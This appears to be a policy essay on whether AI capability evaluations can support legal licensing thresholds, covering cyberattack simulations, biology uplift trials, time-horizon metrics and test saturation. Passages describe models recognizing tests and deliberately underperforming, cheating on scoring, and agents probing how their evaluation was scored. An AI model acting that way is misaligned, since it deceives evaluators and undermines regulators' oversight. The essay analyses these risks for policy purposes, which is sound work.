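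An attack could still be inexpensive even if a model fails at it 300 times. Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. If each attempt costs $10 and one in 100 succeeds, a success costs about $1,000. A real target might notice the failed attempts and block the attacker, which would raise the cost.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose a model can always break into a fifth of networks, because it knows the software they use, but can never break into the rest. If evaluators build a single imitation hospital network, there is an 80 percent chance that the model can't break into it. They would learn no more from 300 failures there than from one. One attempt on each of 30 different networks would almost certainly reveal the ability. So if a statute specified only a minimum number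 of attempts, evaluators could meet it by repeating the same test and learn very little about what the model can do.

### The 32-step attack

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, shows how much uncertainty remains after ten attempts at a realistic cost. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs with a budget of 100 million tokens each.

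AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, and reports that it finished 6 of 10 runs. The exact 95 percent intervals for the success rate are about 7 to 65 percent for the earlier checkpoint and 26 to 88 percent for the later one. A regulator couldn't tell from these runs whether either checkpoint would succeed more than half the time.

The intervals also overlap so much that the counts alone don't show that the later checkpoint is better. If the nine successes had been scattered at random among the 20 runs, the later checkpoint would have had at least six of them about 18 percent of the time. Results on AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, make a real improvement more likely. The later checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 runs, and the earlier one had never completed it.

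Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial control systems, such as those that run machinery. After the earlier failure, AISI pointed out that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers. An official who saw only the final result might have concluded that the model lacked an ability that the test had barely examined.

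Claude Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs, yet its true success rate could be as high as 26 percent, which is above the lower end of the range for Mythos Preview. However, it completed an average of 16 steps, compared with 22 for the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint. A law that counted only complete attacks would treat a model that always stopped at step 31 the same as one that always stopped at step 1.

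More tokens might have changed these results too. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven earlier models on the two simulations and found no point at which extra computing stopped helping. AISI reported that the first Mythos Preview checkpoint was also still improving at 100 million tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues found that the later checkpoint leveled off before that limit on The Last Ones. Its four failures are therefore less likely to be due to a small token budget, though a different harness could still have helped.

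The difference between the checkpoints matters for any license gate because a developer could submit one version for testing and release a stronger one under the same name, without intending to deceive anyone. The license would have to identify the exact version tested and require at least some new tests when the developer changes it.

### Models that recognize a test

These calculations assume that a model tries as hard for an evaluator as it would for an attacker. That may be wrong, because models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that evaluation awareness had become more common and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

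Suppose a model can complete an attack 30 percent of the time but recognizes nine out of ten tests and deliberately fails them. Its measured success rate would be 3 percent, and it would have a 40 percent chance of failing 30 attempts in a row. After 30 failures, evaluators would conclude that its success rate was probably below 10 percent. If the model recognized every test, running more attempts would not help evaluators detect the capability.

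But a model that recognizes a test doesn't necessarily underperform. Many cyber puzzles are obviously artificial, and models still solve them. AISI explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack its simulated networks, and the model did. Evaluation awareness is therefore a reason to doubt some failures, but not to doubt a success at a difficult task.

Models that deliberately underperformed would be a particular problem for a license gate based on test results. If 5 percent of models did this, the usual statistics wouldn't identify them, because their results would look exactly like those of models that lacked the ability. Evaluators would need other evidence, such as signs in the model's reasoning, and a statute would have to give them enough access to look for it.

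### How large a margin the gaps would require

Supporters of testing reply that regulators can deal with most of this through stronger elicitation and a safety margin. Developers have begun to accept the need for stronger elicitation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, describes one that bases elicitation effort on the resources available to likely attackers. It gave the policy only 75 percent on this point because the company hadn't explained what resources it assumed those attackers would have. Without that detail, outsiders can't judge whether the evaluators tried hard enough.

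A margin then has to cover whatever the evaluators missed. If the earlier limit of 10 percent for the hospital attack applies to what a determined attacker could get the model to do, the regulator can't set the passing score by subtracting the measured gaps from that limit. A larger budget added almost 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, and subtracting that from 10 would make even a score of zero too high.

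Dividing the limit by the gap gives a usable reduced limit. The table below does this for the gaps between harnesses and shows how many consecutive failures would demonstrate, at 95 percent confidence, that a model was below the reduced limit.

| Comparison | Increase in score | Reduced limit | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's harnesses and the developers' own | None detected | 10% | 29 |
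| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 1.6 times | 6.3% | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | 2.9 times | 3.5% | 85 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, from Meta's test to Naptime | 20 times | 0.5% | 598 |

These ratios come from programming tasks, games and small puzzles, and may not apply to an attack on a hospital. The first row's ratio also comes from evaluators who already had a good harness, and the last row's from a test that prevented the model from reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's ratio is low partly because its score couldn't rise much above 99.9 percent. A margin of about three seems a reasonable starting point for skilled evaluators who use the developer's own memory features and large token budgets. For an evaluator who uses one standard harness and a small budget, even a margin of 20 might be too small.

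A margin can also lead the test to block models that meet the limit. A model that succeeded in 1 percent of attempts would satisfy the 3.5 percent limit, and even if better elicitation tripled its success rate, it would remain well below 10 percent. But it would have a 57 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 85 attempts, so a rule that required 85 straight failures would block it more often than not. The regulator could avoid many of these false positives by running several hundred attempts and allowing a few successes. That test would be more expensive, but it would be fairer to the developer than a smaller one that allows none.

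*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, calls for more precise ways to quantify risk, partly to reduce the need for large safety margins. It describes this as an important open area of research. Until that work is further along, a regulator could ask evaluators to keep increasing the token budget until the score stops rising. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth as weak when ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point to the score.

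None of the ten models tested on the cyber puzzles met that condition, so in cybersecurity the regulator would have to estimate what lies beyond the largest budget tested. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If it continued to gain the same amount with each doubling, it would reach about 48 percent with 500 million tokens, at roughly $100 per attempt, which a criminal group could afford. A regulator who based a license on the 2-million-token result would therefore need to state in it that the finding applied only at that budget, and would have no good reason to assume that attackers would stop there.

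## Does a test score measure the danger the law is concerned with?

Evaluators could bring out everything a model can do, score it correctly, and still measure something other than the danger a law names. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. For example, a written driving exam tests knowledge of traffic rules well but is a poor way to judge whether someone can drive on ice.

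A law on biological weapons is meant to prevent attacks, but most tests consist of questions about laboratory work. A regulator who concludes from a high score that a model is dangerous has to assume that the model can help a person do that work, and that a person who can do it could carry out an attack. Researchers have tested whether models help people in a laboratory, with mixed results, but they have almost no direct evidence on whether people with laboratory skills could carry out an attack.

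### What benchmark makers usually show

Few makers of tests for language models check them against real work. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, searched them for new benchmarks, and had 29 experts assess the 445 that met their criteria. They found that:

- 78.2 percent defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
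- Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks.
- 31.2 percent compared their results with a more realistic setting.
- 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4 percent presented any evidence of construct validity.

These academic benchmarks, published up to 2024, covered subjects such as reasoning and programming, so the percentages may not hold for dangerous-capability evaluations. The experts also had to use judgment, and two experts assessing the same paper agreed only moderately. Even so, a legislature that wrote a published benchmark into law could not assume that anyone had checked what it measures.

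Bean and colleagues also warn that a test can accidentally measure an extra skill, such as following the required answer format. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a new model with downloadable weights, describes this problem in three biology tests. The instructions marked the place for the answer with a word that began with a dollar sign. Some models copied the dollar sign, which would have caused the scoring software to treat their answers as missing, so Reflection AI removed it before scoring. Without that correction, a regulator might have mistaken a formatting error for a lack of biology knowledge.

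Evaluators can also compare tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity) and that tests should distinguish between different abilities (discriminant validity). Among the 13 models that Reflection AI compared, Beam came eighth on a test of general molecular biology, tied for third on virology and came first on human pathogens. The pathogen test may measure something that general biology tests miss. However, it has only 100 questions, so each score has a margin of error of almost ten percentage points, and the top models' scores were much closer together than that. Even perfect agreement between the tests would not show that any of them predicts what happens in a laboratory.

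### High scores on virology questions

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological security, developed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well people and models solve problems that come up in experiments. Developers have relied on such results when deciding whether to add safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, which gives these scores:

| Who answered | Score |
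|---|---|
| Leading human experts | 22% |
| Novices with help from language models | 28% |
| The latest language models alone | 55–61% |

The scoring exaggerates the gap between Beam and the experts. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a test-taker gets credit only for choosing every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose each question has six statements and mistakes are independent. A test-taker who judges 77 percent of the statements correctly would score about 21 percent, and one who judges 90 percent correctly would score about 53 percent. Reflection AI reports similar scores for the questions without images, 21.1 percent for experts and 52 percent for Beam. So a model can score more than twice as high as the experts while being only somewhat better at judging individual statements.

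The scores still show that the models contain a lot of knowledge about practical virology, but not whether a novice can use it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) examined that question in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had language models and the internet, while others had only the internet. They worked on eight sets of biology tasks, entirely on computers, for up to 13 hours on the longest.

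Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they did better than experts on three of the four sets that experts had also attempted. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' ability. They may have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. A regulator who estimated novices' performance from the models' own scores would have overestimated it, even for work done on a computer.

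### The laboratory trial

The only large randomized trial in a physical laboratory found much less benefit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to language models and the internet, and the other half access to the internet only. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Nobody taught them the techniques, and they chose their own materials from a list.

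Before the trial began, the team decided that its main outcome would be completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate the team assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

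One fewer person completed the core sequence in the group with models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone was 6.6 percent, the rate with models could have been from about 1.6 to 17 percent.

The trial was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit from the models, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent.

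After seeing how few people had finished, the team combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74, which would mean success is about a quarter less likely, to 2.62. The team estimated about an 85 percent chance that models help at all. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an assumption that closely reproduces the 85 percent figure, there is about a 13 percent chance that models at least double the likelihood of success on a typical task. A regulator could reasonably decide that this chance justifies stronger security for a model's weights but not a ban on the model.

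Partial progress is some further evidence that the models helped. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team monitored, and those of them who managed to grow cells did so about six days sooner. But these are weaker outcomes than finishing, and the team did much of this analysis after the fact.

The models that Zhang and colleagues tested on a screen came largely from the same generation as those in the laboratory, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Estimated uplift was 4.16 times on a screen and about 1.4 times in the laboratory, with intervals that come close but don't overlap. The studies had different participants and definitions of success, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that a law that relied on question sets would have overstated how much these models helped novices with physical work.

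### Why the models didn't help more

How reassuring the trial is about newer models depends on what limited the participants. If they lacked practical skill, a better model might not help much, but if the models gave them bad advice, better ones could change the result.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, who work with SecureBio and the research organization RAND, published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* in November 2026. They analyzed the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks and found evidence of bad advice. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments from a supplied set, which needs no manual skill.

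In the original analysis, 56 people in the group with models requested the right fragments and only 12 of them succeeded, an apparent success rate of 21 percent at the hands-on stage. However, many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments, and according to the notebooks, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41 percent. The hands-on success rate for everyone may be lower, since people who chose well may also have been more skilled at the hands-on work, but poor advice seems to explain a good part of the failure.

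Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio also developed the virology test, so it has some interest in defending the test's relevance, but the notebooks are good evidence of what the participants did.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. The available evidence comes from computer-based tests that resemble laboratory work more closely than a list of statements does. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records that a real laboratory had when it faced a decision and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the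 right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints suggested that they had the necessary knowledge.

That result points to a weakness that virology questions could miss, because a question already tells the model which problem to solve. But the evidence is thin because the test has only 20 tasks and each agent tried each task once. The grading also rewards agreement with the laboratory's actual decisions, so an agent could lose points for an equally good alternative. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, similarly argues that older tests based on charts selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work. It introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data instead.

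### From laboratory skill to an attack

A novice who completed every task in the trial would still have had more work to do to produce a weapon. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask participants to combine the steps into one project. They caution that the results don't show whether someone could set up a working laboratory or finish such a project alone. Participants also didn't have to spread anything, which Narayanan and Kapoor count among the hardest parts.

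These omissions made the trial easier than a real attempt, but other features made it harder. Participants could not ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions, and they had only eight weeks. A patient attacker would face none of these restrictions. Hong and colleagues say their results shouldn't be treated as a worst-case estimate.

Experts disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object to treating practical know-how as a single obstacle. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

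The trial partly supports them. More than half of the 76 novices who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be much harder. But only five of the 76 completed the whole core sequence, so learning one technique is very different from completing a project. The claim about the simplest route to misuse rests on professional experience, and no ethical experiment could test it directly.

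A court or regulator would therefore have measurements for the early part of the chain and expert opinion for the rest. Many other areas of law work that way, but the official should separate the two in any written decision. Another laboratory could repeat the finding that a model scored 61 percent on pathogen questions, but the conclusion that the model would help someone carry out an attack is a judgment that draws on that finding.

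### One model, three time horizons

Tests of what a model can do on its own have a similar problem, and a single scoring rule can create the gap between the score and the danger. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, depends on such a rule, though it looks convenient for a statute. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

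Suppose a law required a license for any model with a time horizon of at least 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | Result under the law |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 11.3 hours | No license needed |
| Intermediate | 71 hours | License needed |
| Most lenient | More than 270 hours | License needed, with at least 11 times the threshold |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and any threshold between 11.3 and 270 hours would fall between them. More testing would not settle which figure is correct, because they measure different things about the same runs.

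If Congress is worried that AI systems will soon do most AI research, a cheated run probably should count as a failure, because a model that tricks the scoring software hasn't produced a program its developer could use. But this strict rule works badly if Congress is worried about a model that acts outside its developer's control. Finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is the sort of behavior the law would be meant to catch, and the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in seem to have been looking for information about how their evaluation was scored. Yet the rule lowers a model's time horizon each time the model cheats, which makes it more likely to avoid needing a license.

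The strict and lenient figures are still useful together. The model might have succeeded honestly in some of the runs where it cheated but not in others, so counting them all as failures gives a low estimate of its honest ability and counting them all as successes gives a high one. A law could require a license when even the low estimate exceeds 24 hours, and exempt a model when even the high estimate is below that. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates are on either side of 24 hours, so the regulator would have to examine the runs. It would also need a separate count of how often the model cheated, since neither estimate measures its tendency to cheat.

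A time horizon is also only indirect evidence of how much a model speeds up research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a more direct method. METR randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person could spend eight hours of their own working time speeding up a program that trains a model. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

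METR's pilot, published as a preliminary note, measures what people achieve with a model, which is closer to what a law on AI research would be concerned with. But it covers one task and compares two models with each other, so it can't show how much either improves on working without AI. A developer or regulator could apply the same design to other threats, but only where a safe task closely resembles the dangerous one.

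### Thresholds in ordinary language

After the tests, someone still has to decide whether the results meet the threshold's wording. In 2025, for example, small trials with novices suggested that Claude Opus 4 gave notable help with plans to acquire biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to place the model under a stricter safety level. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all added precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background.

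In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both conclusions can be true, because a model might save a skilled team months of work on a known weapon without enabling the team to create a new one. But a law restricting any model able to give "significant help" with chemical or biological weapons would have covered Mythos 5, while a law that copied Anthropic's threshold would not have, at least on Anthropic's reading of the evidence.

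Officials would have to decide how different a weapon must be to count as novel, and whether helping a team succeed sooner counts as significant help if the team could have succeeded anyway. Adding questions to the test wouldn't settle either point. Officials would also have to decide whether the law applies only when a model is shown to have crossed the line, or whenever no one can rule out that it has. The 2025 precautions took the second, more cautious approach. If a statute left this choice open, a developer and a regulator could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the law applied.

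Reflection AI's threshold, by contrast, is relative to other models. It rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Beam scored 61 percent on the pathogen test, the highest of the 13 models, against an expert reference point of 31 percent. But another model scored 60.7 percent, so an attacker who couldn't get Beam could download a model that is about as knowledgeable.

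Comparing a new model with what is already available is a sensible way to estimate the effect of one release. Used as a legal threshold, though, the comparison could allow the danger to grow without limit, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten developers released models in turn, each scoring three points higher than the last, no single release would look like a material change, but the best available score would rise by 30 points. A legislature that wanted to limit total risk would need a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do with the internet alone.

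Even a numerical threshold needs careful wording, because the same result can meet a relative threshold and miss an absolute one. Using a statistical model, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models make success in the core sequence of the laboratory trial about 1.3 times as likely, which would raise a success rate of 6.6 percent to about 8.7 percent. A law that restricted models for increasing the success rate by a quarter of its starting value would cover this result, but a law that required an increase of five percentage points would not. The estimate is also uncertain enough that the true effect could be above or below either threshold.

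### Whether a biased proxy is still useful

Supporters of testing can reply that a proxy doesn't have to match the danger as long as people know which way it errs. A regulator can trust a clean result from a test that always overstates the danger, or a warning from one that always understates it.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a simple equation that helps to examine this reply. They write a benchmark score as

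*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

where *q* is the model's true quality, *ξ* is systematic bias, *ε* is random noise and *B* is the benchmark's validity. A more valid benchmark reduces the noise, but the bias remains. The reply works only if the regulator knows whether *ξ* is positive or negative for the model in question. That is often hard, because several biases can operate at once. A model that saw the test questions during training will score too high, while weak elicitation makes its score too low.

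In mid-2025, virology question sets seem to have overstated how much models helped novices in the laboratory. A low score should therefore have been reassuring, but advanced models no longer get low scores. All 13 models that Reflection AI tested on human pathogens scored between 48.3 and 61 percent, well above the expert reference point, so a regulator who cleared only models below that point would have cleared none of them.

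The regulator also can't assume that the bias stays the same for newer models or other users. If Rodriguez and colleagues are right that recent models give better advice, the gap between question sets and laboratory results has probably narrowed. The score may even understate the danger when the user is a trained virologist, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. Zhang and colleagues point out that testing a model with single questions could underestimate or overestimate what a person can do with it over many hours.

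*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology and measured what each model knew, how well it resisted pressure to help with something harmful, and how usable its harmful answers were. The three measures were only weakly or moderately related across the models, so a regulator could not use a knowledge score in place of the other two.

Jin and colleagues used a language model to grade resistance and harm, then compared its grades with those of three human experts. On a 100-point scale, the model scored resistance 23.8 points higher than the experts did, which made the tested models look safer, and harm 18.4 points higher, which made them look more dangerous. A regulator could subtract the average error, but the correction might be wrong for any particular model. The grader's ranking partly matched the experts', with a correlation of 0.63 for harm,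 where 1 would be perfect agreement. Jin and colleagues use the grader's scores only to rank models, whereas a fixed legal threshold would require a measure of absolute risk.

The time horizon case fits the reply best because the scoring rule determines the direction of each error. A regulator can therefore trust a low estimate that is above the threshold or a high estimate that is below it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two estimates are too far apart to show whether its time horizon exceeds a 24-hour threshold.

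Learning the direction of the error in biology takes more trials with people, which are slow. An eight-week trial would take 56 of the 60 days that the NSA could have under the American AI Security Act, before anyone analyzed the results. It would also need more than 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from the same low starting rate. A regulator could more realistically run such trials on a few models and use the results to interpret other models' question-set scores. It would then have to decide how different a new model could be before the old trials no longer applied.

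## How long a legal threshold stays meaningful

A license gate can go out of date in three ways. The test can saturate, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish between them. The model can change after officials clear it, because someone trains it further or connects it to better tools. The threshold can also stop marking danger, because defenses have improved or anyone can now download a model with the same ability.

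### Tests that run out of hard tasks

METR's time horizon shows how quickly a test can saturate. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a skilled person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Only five take 16 hours or more. On May 8, a little over three months later, METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

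With so few long tasks, a few results can change the estimate a lot. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. If capability doubles every four months, that range covers 14 months of progress, and a legal threshold of 24 hours would fall within the interval. METR is more confident in comparisons between models, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

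METR's November 20 update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Tasks like this may take longer to saturate, but people have to grade them. A legislature would therefore have to choose between tests that a computer can score consistently and tests that are likely to last.

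AISI has had similar trouble with cyberattacks. It first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months, later shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and then reported models above both trends. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the agency's hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

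The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test network, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*, the UK's AI minister said no model had originally been expected to pass until the following year. Each of the three models solved the network either every time or never, so a safety margin based on success rates would have given no early warning.

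A developer could also challenge a license refusal based on this test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one Windows protection, that nobody was defending the network, and that a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. But AISI expects a better harness, a larger budget or human help could improve the models' results.

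A saturated test can still provide some information. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores on Zero Energy, but the median successful run cost $429 with the first and $168 with the second. But the test can no longer support a claim that the best models lack the ability. Painter (2025), then METR's policy director, predicted this problem in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*. At the time, developers' case for safety rested mostly on what their models couldn't do. He suggested that duties might have to depend on other signs, such as incident reports or how much people use a model for AI research.

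Esposito and Zhang give a formula for how much one task helps to distinguish the best models:

*d* = *φ*(*θ* − *c*)(1 − *z*)

Here *θ* is the task's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the best models, and *z* measures, from 0 to 1, how far developers or their models have been able to prepare for the task. The function *φ* is highest when *θ* equals *c*. A task is therefore most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage, and it is useless if models have fully prepared for it. As *c* rises, old tasks lose their value, and Esposito and Zhang assume that new ones become steeply more expensive because few experts can write them. Capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2.4 in the five months that Zero Energy took to build, so designers have to make tests much harder than the models available during development can manage.

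### How far capability moves while officials work

If capability doubles every *D* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*) in *t* months. The table shows this growth over the two possible review periods in the American AI Security Act and over two years of rulemaking. It uses AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks and the four-month doubling time in METR's original chart.

| Doubling time | After 30 days | After 60 days | After two years |
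|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.09 times | 1.19 times | 8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.16 times | 1.34 times | 34 times |
| 4 months | 1.19 times | 1.41 times | 64 times |

The time it takes to write the rule is a much larger problem than the time it takes to review a model. Competitors improve during a review, but the model under review doesn't. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of six hours when Congress decides to require a license above 24 hours. At the four-month doubling rate, the best model would pass that threshold after eight months. If the rule took effect after two years, the best model would be at 384 hours by then, and a model seven months behind it would be at about 114. The threshold would no longer separate the most advanced models from the rest.

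A threshold could still be right after many models have crossed it. If danger begins at 24 hours, it doesn't shrink when many models pass that point, and a legislature might want the gate to cover all of them. Developers have a commercial reason to call a threshold outdated once their own models cross it, so a regulator should ask for evidence that the danger has changed.

The table also assumes that growth on METR's and AISI's tasks reflects growth in dangerous ability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this growth overstates progress in real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time has grown much more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

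OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports somewhat different results at lower success rates. It estimates that between March and October 2026, agents' success rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Even a doubling every seven months would multiply that length almost 11 times in two years.

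Lawmakers would have trouble setting a threshold for where models will be when the rule takes effect, because forecasts have been too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that GPT-6 Astra, in 2026, can do tasks 15 to 40 minutes long without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had predicted that models would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

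### Models that change after clearance

A clearance can lose its meaning even if the developer changes nothing, because someone may build a better harness for the model, as Naptime was for GPT-4 Turbo. New versions also arrive faster than outsiders can examine them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR reviewed the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29, so the company's most capable model probably changed during the review.

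METR says measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. The process includes about 1,000 runs, followed by human checks for cheating. A September copy of its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published estimate. METR chooses what to measure, and a government tester with a larger budget could do more. But a statute that required a full evaluation after every update would need far more capacity than METR has.

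### Thresholds that stop marking danger

A gate can also go out of date when the test and the model stay the same, because models whose weights anyone can download may catch up. AISI found that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects downloadable models to match GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

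If a 60-day review delayed a closed model while developers of downloadable models kept the same pace, the gap of four to seven months would shrink to two to five months. Defenders would still gain 60 days before anyone could use the closed model. But once a comparable model is available to download, blocking the closed one does little to stop criminals. Blocking it can still prevent harm from the model acting outside its developer's control, because that danger depends on how that particular model tends to behave.

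Painter described how this complicates a company's own limits, since a developer may believe that equally dangerous models are already available and that crossing its red line would add no risk. METR's early proposal for company policies would have let the developer continue in this case, but only if it told the authorities that the overall risk had become intolerable and argued for government intervention. Similarly, once blocking models at a threshold no longer helps, a statute could make the threshold trigger a duty to warn hospitals and other likely targets instead.

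Better defenses have the opposite effect and can make a threshold too strict. The earlier estimate of one hospital disaster per century was based on a 5 percent success rate for attacks that got past the safeguards. If hospitals fixed known software flaws within hours, as Haigh recommends, and that rate fell to 1 percent, the same model would cause a fifth as many disasters.

As a test ages, it can also stop resembling the real systems it represents. Zero Energy's computers run software whose security updates predate September 2026. If a statute named that network as its test, models would still attack the same software in 2028, and the task would get easier as researchers published more flaws in it. Haigh advised organizations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and a legal threshold rests on the same kind of analysis.

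### What developers did with their own thresholds

Company policies show how commercial pressure affects thresholds. Painter explains that the original idea was for a developer to name the abilities it wasn't ready to handle and, if a model approached those abilities, stop advancing until its safeguards were ready.

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new policy relies instead on safety roadmaps and published risk reports. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This exception resembles the problem Painter described, and better tests alone wouldn't remove it. A law that bound every developer would weaken the case for such an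 exception, at least among the companies it covered.

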